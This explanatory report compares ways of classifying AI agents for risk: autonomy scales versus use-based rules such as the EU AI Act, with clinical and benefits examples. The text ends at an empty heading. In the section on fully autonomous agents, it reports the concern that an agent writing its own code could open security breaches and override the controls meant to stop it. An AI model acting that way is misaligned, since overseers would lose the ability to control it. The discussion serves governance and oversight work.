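# Classifying AI agents for risk by autonomy level or by task performed

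## What it means for an agent to act on records, and to classify it for risk

An AI agent is an AI system that works toward a goal over several steps by calling tools that act on other systems. A tool might search a database, book an appointment, pay a supplier or send a message. A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can change a record itself. A record is stored information that people or other systems rely on, such as a patient chart, a bank account or a benefits file.

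Organisations and regulators therefore have to decide which agents need the strictest controls, and they sort agents mainly by autonomy level or by task. Autonomy level is a grade for how far an agent decides and acts without a human directing or approving it. Task covers what the agent is for and which actions it takes. The two methods can rank the same agents very differently. A program that summarises public web pages without supervision is highly autonomous but can do little damage, while an assistant that follows a fixed script may still send a patient the wrong drug.

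There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. An agent's central component is a language model, which receives written instructions and selects the next step. The agent also has tools, controls and logs, and sometimes a memory of earlier sessions. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space, which is all the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to choose among them. For example, a software agent that may read any file without asking, but write to none, has a good deal of autonomy and a small action space.

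### From a tool call to a changed record

A tool call is one request by an agent to another system, such as a database query or a payment order. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) set agents 100 tasks from real consultations between physicians, each with a working copy of an electronic health record behind the same kind of interface that commercial vendors use. In a task that ends in a new medication order, the model receives the instruction and a list of its 14 tools, with the details each one needs. It replies with structured text that names the tool for creating medication orders and gives the patient, drug, dose and frequency. The chart does not change until the agent framework, the ordinary software around the model, reads this text and passes the request to the server that holds the record. The server then stores the new order and returns a copy. The framework adds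 that reply to the history, and the model uses the longer history to produce its next call. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. Tasks needed 27 tool calls on average.

The model's request and the server's change are separate steps, so the framework can hold a request and ask a person before the record changes. It also means that an agent can be told a request succeeded when the record has not changed. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 agent runs on MedAgentBench, an older clinical test whose software checks only that a write request is well formed and then replies that it succeeded. The agents issued 189 service requests, and the record server afterwards held none of them. Some orders went to an address that the server would have refused, yet the agents received the same confirmation. This is a shortcut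 in the test, and its developers disclosed it. In a clinic, the same flaw would leave a doctor believing that a blood test was on order when no laboratory had received the request. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by querying the server after each run to check whether the order was there.

### Reading, writing, deleting and disclosing

An agent that reads a record leaves it unchanged. Writing creates or alters an entry, and deleting removes one, along with any information that existed only there. Disclosing passes the contents to someone outside the organisation. This may leave the record unchanged, but no later edit to the record can undo the disclosure.

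In practice, one action can fall into more than one category. Sending a prescription is a write, because it creates an order at the pharmacy, and also a disclosure, because it gives the pharmacy the patient's details. Reading a chart is also a disclosure if an outside company hosts the model, since the text leaves the clinic as soon as the agent opens the chart. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested only models that a hospital could run on its own machines, for settings where patient data is not allowed to go to a hosted service.

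A hypothetical clinic will serve as the running example. Its agent can take six actions.

| Action | Kind | What changes | What an error might lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a chart | Read | Nothing in the record | Details of the wrong patient guide later steps |
| Draft a note | Write | An unsigned draft | A clinician signs a false statement into the chart |
| Move an appointment | Write | The clinic's schedule | The patient misses care or receives it late |
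| Change a medication list | Write | A list that later checks use | Later prescriptions rest on false information |
| Send a prescription | Write and disclose | An order at the pharmacy | The patient takes the wrong drug or dose |
| Delete a duplicate chart | Delete | One chart disappears | An allergy noted only in that chart disappears too |

The agents in PhysicianBench had close counterparts of most of these tools, though none for deletion.

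A change to one record can have effects far beyond that record. Suppose the clinic's agent, while tidying a medication list, removes a blood thinner that the patient still takes. Weeks later the patient asks to renew an anti-inflammatory painkiller. An automatic check of the list finds no drug interaction, so the order goes to the pharmacy, even though the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. Every step after the first worked as designed, and restoring the blood thinner to the list does not take back the painkillers the patient already has at home. IMDA gives a commercial example, in which the model makes up a stock figure and later steps reorder far too much or too little as a result.

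The last links of that chain already exist in Utah. In January 2026 the state began a trial with Doctronic, a health-technology company whose system of cooperating agents renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the steps. Patients prove their identity and photograph the old label. The system queries Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data between American prescribers and pharmacies, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and sends the order to the pharmacy if its guidelines permit a renewal.

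Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that the system would eventually handle renewals without a human in ordinary cases. About three months in, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Utah has since extended the idea from renewals to new prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that an app from Nolla Health began in October to select acne treatments from eight creams and gels and send the prescriptions to a pharmacy. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent.

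### Likelihood and severity

Risk has two parts: likelihood, or how probable a harm is, and severity, or how bad it is if it happens. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm of an action:

expected harm = likelihood × severity

An example with invented numbers shows why a risk estimate needs both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Suppose the clinic's agent gets one appointment in 50 wrong and one prescription in 1,000, and that a wasted trip counts as 1 unit of harm and a hospital admission as 500. Moving an appointment then has an expected harm of 0.02, and sending a prescription has one of 0.5. Sending a prescription is therefore 25 times as risky, even though prescribing errors are 20 times rarer. Because multiplying likelihood by severity can give a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe the same score, an organisation may want to look at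 the two separately before it settles on a class.

IMDA lists autonomy and task complexity as factors in likelihood. Its factors in severity are the field of use, whether the agent can write as well as read, and whether its changes can be easily undone. If that division is right, an autonomy grade alone measures something about how often an agent will go wrong, but little about how severe the consequences will be. The division is IMDA's judgement, however, not a measured result.

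Likelihood is hard to estimate even for a single action. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave agents the same task five times with identical inputs. When they used a small open model with a setting that made its output more random, the set of orders differed across the five runs in all 43 tasks that produced any order. In 28 of those tasks, the code, the dose or the substance under test differed. With the same model at a nearly deterministic setting, none of those three details differed in any task. Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that such variation exists, and their rates should not be applied to stronger models. But stronger models vary too. GPT-5.5, the best of the twelve models that Liu and colleagues had tested by May 2026, completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt but only 28% on all three attempts.

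Results from the Utah trial show how much the two parts of risk can differ. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that, over five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The 9% measures disagreement rather than harm. In an earlier set of disagreements, none was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, although the company being tested supplied those ratings.

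Severity also depends on context. IMDA uses scheduling meetings as its example of something an agent can easily correct, but warns in the same guidance that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health. Both points are fair, because moving a routine check-up by a week does little harm, while the same tool call on a chemotherapy session could do a great deal.

### What a risk class is for

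A risk class is a label that carries consequences. It decides which tests an agent must pass before use, which of its actions need a human's approval, which records of its work the organisation keeps, and which legal duties apply. Four controls will come up repeatedly:

- An approval gate is a point at which the agent cannot proceed until a human approves the proposed action.
- Logging is the keeping of a record of what the agent requested, what changed and who approved it.
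- Interruption is pausing or stopping an agent while it is working.
- Reversal is restoring the state that existed before an action.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that agents that carry out sequences of steps need limited permissions, an audit trail, a way to recover from errors, and a way to reach a human.

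A small case reported by IMDA shows how a task's risk class can determine the controls on an agent. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The lowest-risk tier, which includes password resets, covers about 60% of all requests. In this tier, the agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. In the middle tier, which covers about 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

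An agent's risk class matters more when the law restricts its task. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived those requirements for the trial. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic argued that a routine refill is a lower-risk encounter and should receive less regulatory scrutiny. The state's Medical Licensing Board asked officials to suspend the trial. TechTarget reported that the board believes a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment of doses, side effects and interactions. The two sides disagreed about whether a renewal is clerical work or a medical decision, and the agent's risk class depends on the answer.

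### Three things one can classify

Someone who assigns a risk class to "the agent" may be classifying the whole system, a use (the purpose for which an organisation deploys it), or an action (a single step that has an effect, usually one tool call). A use is made up of many actions. "Task-based classification" can refer to classifying uses or actions, so it helps to say which.

The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, classifies whole systems. It places each agent on one of five levels of agency, according to the agent's permissions, its human oversight and the data it can reach. The company gives low-level agents a light review and middle-level agents an impact assessment, and it sends high-level agents to its technical architects. Under this scheme the clinic's agent would get one grade, probably a high one because it can prescribe and delete, so reading a chart would require the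 same review as sending a prescription.

Utah's regulators start with how the AI is used. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, called the treatment of mild and moderate acne "comparatively low risk" in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Under this approach, the risk class of the clinic's agent depends on the use the clinic writes on the form. "Scheduling and chart administration" would probably put it in a low class, and "managing patients' medication" in a high one. Both descriptions are true of the same software, and an agent approved for scheduling and chart administration still has the tools to manage medication unless somebody removes them.

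The third option assesses each of the agent's six actions separately instead of giving one answer for the whole agent. IMDA recommends human approval before consequential actions, meaning those that would seriously affect a person or organisation if done wrong, or that would be hard to undo. Its examples include editing sensitive data, sending communications and permanently deleting data. On that reading, the clinic's agent could read charts, draft notes and move most appointments by itself, but would need approval before changing a medication list, sending a prescription or deleting a chart.

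Regulators can combine these units. Another Utah trial, with the company August AI, covers one use, refills for stable adults on long-term medication. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the system may authorise a refill but not start a new prescription or change a dose. The limit on actions guards against the vague form, since a company cannot stretch the word "refill" to cover a new drug. It helps less with chains of events. The blood thinner was lost through one small edit to a list, and a reviewer who looked only at that tool call would not have seen the painkiller that came weeks later.

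## Classifying by autonomy level

Engineers graded machines by autonomy level long before large language models existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT set out ten levels for the remote control of undersea machines. At level 1 the human does all the work. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the human.

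A single autonomy level soon looked too coarse, and in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automated work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On their model, the clinic's agent could have a high level for gathering information, reading every chart due for review unprompted, and a low level for choosing an action, leaving the choice of drug to a physician.

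The best-known autonomy scale today is the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale for cars, which has six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2 the car helps with steering and acceleration. At level 3 it drives itself with a human as the fallback, at level 4 it provides its own fallback, and at level 5 it can do this in any environment. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares the SAE levels with scales from other fields. The SAE levels can leave out the task because the task is always driving and a bad enough error is always a crash. An AI agent's errors range from a clumsy summary to a wrong prescription, so a scale for agents that leaves out the task loses much more information about risk.

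### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role. It defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user, and treats this as a choice separate from the model's capability. A developer can make a strong model wait for permission before every step or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. To illustrate this, the paper keeps the model, tools and request fixed and varies only the user's role. The table does the same for the clinic's agent after a nurse asks it to prepare a patient for a diabetes review.

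| Level | User's role | Control the level requires | What the clinic's agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, and invokes or approves each action | The nurse decides what needs doing. The agent drafts a note or finds a free slot when she asks. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Each side can hand work to the other, and both can see progress | The agent proposes a plan. The nurse edits it, keeps the medication list for herself and can take over the rest at any point. |
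| 3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback | The agent does most of the work and asks the nurse for advice. She can request changes but does not take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent seeks approval for consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | The agent moves the appointment and drafts the note. It stops before it sends a prescription, or when it gets stuck. |
| 5 | Observer | An emergency off switch | The agent does everything, including sending the prescription. The nurse can read the log or switch the agent off. |

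The agent has the same six actions at every level. What changes is the chance that somebody catches a mistake before it takes effect.

Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work, and level 4 to tasks with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm. They think level 5 may be justified in a sealed environment, or where human involvement would make the result worse. A developer therefore has to know how much harm a mistake could do before choosing a level, which makes the level look more like a control than a measure of risk. If a hospital restricts its most dangerous agent to level 1 because of that danger, a scheme that sorts agents by level will place it in the lowest-risk class.

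Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, which may be another AI agent. If the clinic's scheduling software calls a separate prescribing agent, the approver at level 4 could be a program. A clinic that treats the grade as proof of human review has to check whether the approver is a person.

IMDA draws on this scale but uses four degrees of human involvement instead of five. It also considers an agent's instructions when assessing autonomy, so an agent given a detailed written procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement, even if a human watches both equally closely.

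### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels in an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A third party, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would issue it. The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer then runs private tests and either grants the certificate or asks for a revised agent or a better case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

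A certificate covers one set of technical specifications (the model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment. If the clinic gave its agent a billing tool, the developer would have to renew the certificate, although renewal might be faster for a minor change. Approval by use doesn't require renewal when an agent gains a new tool.

The certificate would also help an assessor decide what to test. This might be long-term planning for an agent at level 4 or 5, and the part that decides when to consult the user for one at level 2 or 3. But the certificate would not show how bad an error could be, and the difference between two levels can be slight. Feng and colleagues judge the risks to be similar for a level 5 agent that can earn money alone and a level 4 agent that needs a simple approval to do so.

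### Scales that grade something else

Many scales that use the word "autonomy" or "agency" measure more than the user's role. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade autonomy separately from efficacy (how far an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They adapt their autonomy scale from the driving levels. The four grades form a profile, which they draw up for systems as different as AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, and Waymo's driverless cars. A profile can show that an approval gate would lower the clinic agent's autonomy grade without changing the reach of its tools.

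Gartner (2026), a business research firm, instead combines autonomy and access in one ladder of four levels:

- Observe: the agent can only read, and only the person who asked sees the output. Controls include user authentication and usage logs.
- Advise: the agent drafts or recommends, and a human carries out the action. Gartner adds accuracy tests and training for users.
- Act with approval: the agent can write data or send messages, but a human approves every action. This level needs security testing, audit trails and a plan for incidents.
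- Act autonomously: the agent acts within set limits while humans review exceptions and logs. Gartner adds continuous monitoring, rapid rollback and circuit breakers, which halt the agent when it crosses a threshold.

When the clinic's agent drafts a note, its autonomy level depends on its access. It is at the "advise" level if it displays the draft for a clinician to copy. If it saves the same text in the chart system as an unsigned draft, it has write access and belongs at a higher level.

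Gartner warns organisations not to confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access, but a single scale of autonomy levels makes the two harder to separate. An agent that can edit one calendar and an agent that can delete every chart both reach the top level if they act by themselves. MSD's five levels of agency have the same problem because they also mix access with oversight. Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents. Its announcement gives no method for that figure, so the prediction is weak evidence for the scale.

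Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, present another scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). It grades how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses a branch, then a tool and its inputs, and then which steps to run and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

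An agent's grade can be very different depending on the scale. Suppose one program feeds public web pages to a model in a fixed order, with no supervision, and shows the summaries to the person who set it up. The clinic's agent plans its own steps and moves appointments without approval, but asks before it prescribes or deletes. The three scales would probably grade the two as follows.

| Scale | What it grades | Web page summariser | Clinic's agent |
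|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's involvement | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gartner | Approval and write access | 1 of 4 | Between 3 and 4 of 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of program flow | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A rule that requires strict controls "for highly autonomous agents" would therefore mean little until it named a scale.

### Why autonomy might raise risk

The case for using autonomy as a risk class starts from three premises. A more autonomous agent passes fewer checks before its actions take effect, behaves less predictably and takes more actions per hour. The earlier formula for expected harm can be extended to show where each premise enters:

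expected harm per hour = actions per hour × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × severity

Suppose again that one prescription in 1,000 is wrong and that each error causes 500 units of harm. If a physician approves ten prescriptions an hour and catches 80% of the errors, the expected harm is 10 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 500 = 1 unit per hour. If the agent sends 100 an hour with no review, the expected harm rises to 100 × 0.001 × 1 × 500 = 50 units per hour. The numbers are invented, but they show how the tenfold effect of higher volume and the fivefold effect of removing review multiply.

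The claim about checks is close to true by definition, since each step up most scales removes some human decisions. But a level specifies who is supposed to check, and that person may approve without checking. If the physician clicks "approve" without reading, the share of errors nobody catches is 1, just as it would be at level 5. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4, and Gartner warns that approvals can degrade under time pressure and create a false sense of safety. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also cites research by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when a human needed to take over. The later section on human approval covers how often approvers miss errors.

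The claim about predictability is easier to test. IMDA reasons that an agent free to choose its own steps is less predictable and therefore more likely to err. Lassiter and Bent describe a way to measure consistency across repeated runs of one task. The tester counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. The score is 1 minus the average of this ratio over all pairs of runs. Suppose the clinic's agent reads a chart, changes the medication list and sends a prescription in one of two runs, but skips the medication list in the other. The sequences differ by one edit and the longer one has three steps, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

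Such a score describes a deployment, and so does an autonomy level. The same model can follow a fixed script in one clinic and plan freely in another. An agent's behavior also depends on its tools. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that runs unsupervised all day can do little that is unexpected if it can use only a calculator. A regulator would therefore learn little about how any particular agent behaves from a register of models by autonomy level.

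Speed matters because, as IMDA points out, an agent may complete an unauthorised action before any oversight mechanism detects it. A faster prescribing agent may send more wrong prescriptions before anybody notices, even if the clinic's limited number of patients means it sends no more prescriptions in a year. If a fault doubles every dose and the first complaint arrives after three hours, the clinic has 30 patients to contact if the agent sends ten prescriptions an hour, and 300 if it sends 100.

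However, one agent can work at several levels. The clinic's agent might move hundreds of appointments alone but wait for a physician before each prescription. Grading the agent by its most autonomous action would put prescribing in a strict class because of scheduling, while grading it by its least autonomous action would leave the unsupervised scheduling without close review. Cihon and colleagues found a similar mixture in two of the applications they examined, Dream Team and GraphRAG. Each had one sub-agent that involved a human, while the sub-agents that carried out the work ran without human involvement.

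Even if all three premises hold, they cover only three of the formula's four factors, leaving out severity. Autonomy is therefore worth grading, but it is not enough on its own to classify agents by risk.

Another argument for classifying by autonomy is that it could help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels for this purpose. The proposal is modeled on British law on automated vehicles, which shifts liability away from the occupant while the vehicle drives itself. Users would bear more of the liability for agents at levels 1 to 3, and developers for those at levels 4 and 5. Interface prefers this to classification by use because a general-purpose agent can work in many settings with different risks. But it warns that users might deploy very autonomous agents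 carelessly if they expected to escape liability, and it admits that assigning the levels in practice is a key challenge.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues take the argument from autonomy furthest. They collected descriptions of agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and identified 14 values at issue, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. They then asked what happens to each value as the user cedes more control. They concluded that risk rises with autonomy for privacy, safety and security, but saw benefits as well as risks for assistiveness, efficiency and relevance.

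Mitchell and colleagues object to fully autonomous agents, which they define narrowly as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. At the four lower levels, developers control what code the agent can access, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new code may open a security breach that no developer foresaw, and it could override the controls meant to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify these risks, and recommend semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

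Mitchell and colleagues also answer people who favour full autonomy. Some of these people hope that fully autonomous systems would help explain human intelligence or offset human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that humans should keep some control over any such system that is developed.

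The argument is an ethical analysis and does not estimate how much harm each added level causes. Its definition of full autonomy also works poorly for agents that change records. The clinic's agent could send every prescription with nobody watching and still not count as fully autonomous, because it uses only the tools its developers supplied. An agent that writes and runs code would count, even in a sealed test environment where its mistakes affect no one. Feng and colleagues think such an environment is one of the few settings where level 5 may be justified. The broader claim that people take on more risk as they cede more control applies to the clinic, but the proposed ban would not protect its patients.

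### Criticism from human-factors research

Researchers who study how people work with machines have objected to autonomy levels for years. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the American military stop relying on them. The board argued that levels draw attention to the computer, when designers should decide how the computer and its operators divide the work. That division can also change during a mission. In the clinic, a physician might review renewals in the morning while nobody reviews them overnight.

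Jeffrey Bradshaw and three co-authors made a related criticism in a 2013 article on the "seven deadly myths" of autonomous systems. They called it a myth that autonomy has a single dimension, and separated self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to act without outside control. An agent with plenty of freedom and little competence is particularly dangerous, and a single grade can hide that combination. They also rejected the idea that a machine simply replaces a person. If the clinic stops reviewing each renewal, someone still has to audit the logs and handle the difficult cases, probably with less knowledge of each patient than before.

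Feng and colleagues' scale partly addresses these objections because it describes a relationship between a user and an agent. But it still gives that relationship a single grade, even when the user's role changes from one action to the next.

### How to measure autonomy

A developer can simply declare a level, so a regulator would need a way to check it. Cihon and colleagues tried reading the agent's code, without running the agent. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy:

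- the actions the agent can take
- how far its environment constrains it
- whether its interactions follow a fixed flow
- how often it consults a human
- how well people can monitor it

Much of the evidence for an agent's autonomy level is in its settings. AutoGen, for example, has a setting for human input that can make an agent seek input after every step ("always") or let it run without waiting for any ("never"). Even "always" can mislead, because a developer may have added an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay.

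Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on a result for each. Eight applications got the higher score for actions, generally because they could run arbitrary code, and seven got it for human involvement. All ten had logs. Before the raters settled their differences, their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement. It was lowest, at 0.30, for what actions the agents could take, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework.

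Code inspection requires few resources, avoids the danger of running an unsafe agent, and can compare many agents in the same way. But ten applications built on one framework are a small sample, and code cannot show whether a person pays attention to an approval request. The scoring also loses detail, because an application whose sub-agents have different settings for human input gets the middle score. If the clinic used one sub-agent for prescriptions and another for appointments, and only one of them required human input, the application would get the middle score whichever one it was.

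Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", which involves running the agent. The tester sets a pass mark and first has the agent try the tasks alone. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a user gives approvals and rejections in the next round, then offers advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed to pass. To save time, the tester can start at the level the agent seems likely to have.

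This procedure fits badly with their definition of autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, because an agent that passes alone gets the top grade for being capable. A version of the clinic's agent that often picks the wrong dose and has no approval gate would fail the first round. It might pass only with close supervision, which would earn it a low autonomy grade, but nothing in the clinic would make it wait for that supervision. An assessor would need to test separately how much help the agent needs and how much its design forces it to accept.

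Neither method settles how to compare different patterns of approval. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer might depend on which kinds of action require approval. An assessor grading the clinic agent's autonomy would first have to decide whether requiring approval for prescriptions should lower the grade more than requiring it for appointments.

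## Classifying by the use an agent is put to

Classifying by use avoids that question, because the class depends on what the agent is for and not on how often it asks permission. The largest scheme of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies across all sectors. It has four tiers, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes:

- Prohibited: practices that the EU bans outright, such as social scoring.
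- High risk: systems that must meet strict requirements for design, compliance and monitoring.
- Limited risk: systems with transparency duties. People who use a chatbot, for example, must learn that they are dealing with AI.
- Minimal risk: everything else, which is most AI.

A system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. The first is through Annex I of the Act, which lists laws on regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second is through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

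Two entries in Annex III concern agents that work on records. One covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The other covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud.

### Intended purpose

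A system's class depends on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains this test most fully. The Commission published the draft in May and took comments until 23 July, before formal adoption. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

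The provider must classify the system before it goes on sale, so an agent can be high-risk before anyone uses it. For the uses in Annex III, the European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" and treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the class. Adding a human approval step that lowers an agent's autonomy level therefore does not change its class under the Act.

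### Exemptions and profiling

Some systems on the Annex III list do very little. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
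- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating the files.

The reasoning is that such a system does not materially influence the decision. The provider judges this itself, although the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. There is no further test of how much harm the system could do, so a system that meets a condition may be exempt "despite the fact that certain risks might remain".

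Two of the Commission's examples show that similar uses can be classified differently. In both, a case handler uses a chatbot and makes the final decision. A chatbot that gives the handler facts from a file, such as a claimant's age, is exempt if the handler reviews the information. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about the claimant's eligibility is high-risk.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. Sorting claimants by age is not necessarily profiling, but using their payment history to predict who will repay a loan would be.

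### Two benefits agents

Suppose an advice charity offers claimants an agent that collects their documents, fills in the unemployment benefit form and submits it. The benefits office uses another agent to check each claim, work out the amount and write the decision into the claimant's file. Both agents may run on the same model, and nobody approves their individual steps.

| Question | Agent that files claims | Agent that decides claims |
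|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one? | No | No |
| Does its intended purpose include a use in Annex III? | No. The charity acts for the claimant, not for a public authority. | Yes. It evaluates eligibility and grants benefits. |
| Does it meet a condition for exemption? | The question does not arise | No. Its output settles the outcome. |
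| Does it profile people? | The question does not arise | Probably, if it evaluates their finances or behaviour |
| Class | Not high-risk, but it must disclose that it is AI | High-risk |

The deciding agent would remain high-risk even if it only made recommendations. The European Commission's nearly identical example is a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit and how much to pay.

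The filing agent's class is less stable. If the benefits office put the same agent on its own website, the agent would be working for a public authority, and its class would depend on what it did there. A system that uses anonymised data to suggest support services and pre-fill applications is outside Annex III. A system that translates applications is listed there but exempt. A system that checks applications for signs of fraud is high-risk, even if a human investigates every case it flags, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. A developer could therefore make the filing agent high-risk by adding a fraud check as a minor feature.

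A provider also cannot avoid the tier by splitting a decision among several small agents. The Commission assesses linked components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision, and it applies the same rule to agents that act together for a high-risk purpose. If the filing agent wrote a summary that shaped the deciding agent's verdict, both agents would be in the same class. On a strict reading, a broader passage in the draft could deny the exemption to any component of an interconnected agentic system, even a translation tool that has no influence on the verdict.

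The Act puts the stricter duties on the agent that exercises the authority's power. This is reasonable, but the difference in duties does not reflect how much a claimant could lose. If the filing agent enters the wrong income or misses a deadline, the claimant may lose the same month's money as they would after a wrong decision.

### The Commission's position on agents

The AI Act does not define "AI agent" or treat agents as a separate category, according to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. An agent will typically count as an AI system and contain at least one general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

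The Polish news site Dziennik.pl, which lists the Service Desk among its sources, reported that autonomy and tool use do not automatically make a system high-risk, though they can increase the scale and speed of an error's effects. The Service Desk's answer contains neither statement, but the first is a fair reading of the draft guidelines, under which only intended purpose can bring a system within Annex III. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. In its example, an agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that uses the same underlying technology to summarise meeting notes has only transparency duties.

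Autonomy does matter when the Commission assesses general-purpose models, the language models on which most agents run. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting. A model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) or if the Commission designates it. According to the Service Desk, a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in that designation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, summarises the Act as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

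For the benefits office, a more autonomous model could therefore bring more duties for the company that trained it without changing the deciding agent's class. Autonomy would still affect how the agent's provider meets its own duties. Nannini and colleagues explain that the provider of a high-risk system has to consider the agent's autonomy in its risk management, including which actions need human involvement.

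### When the rules apply

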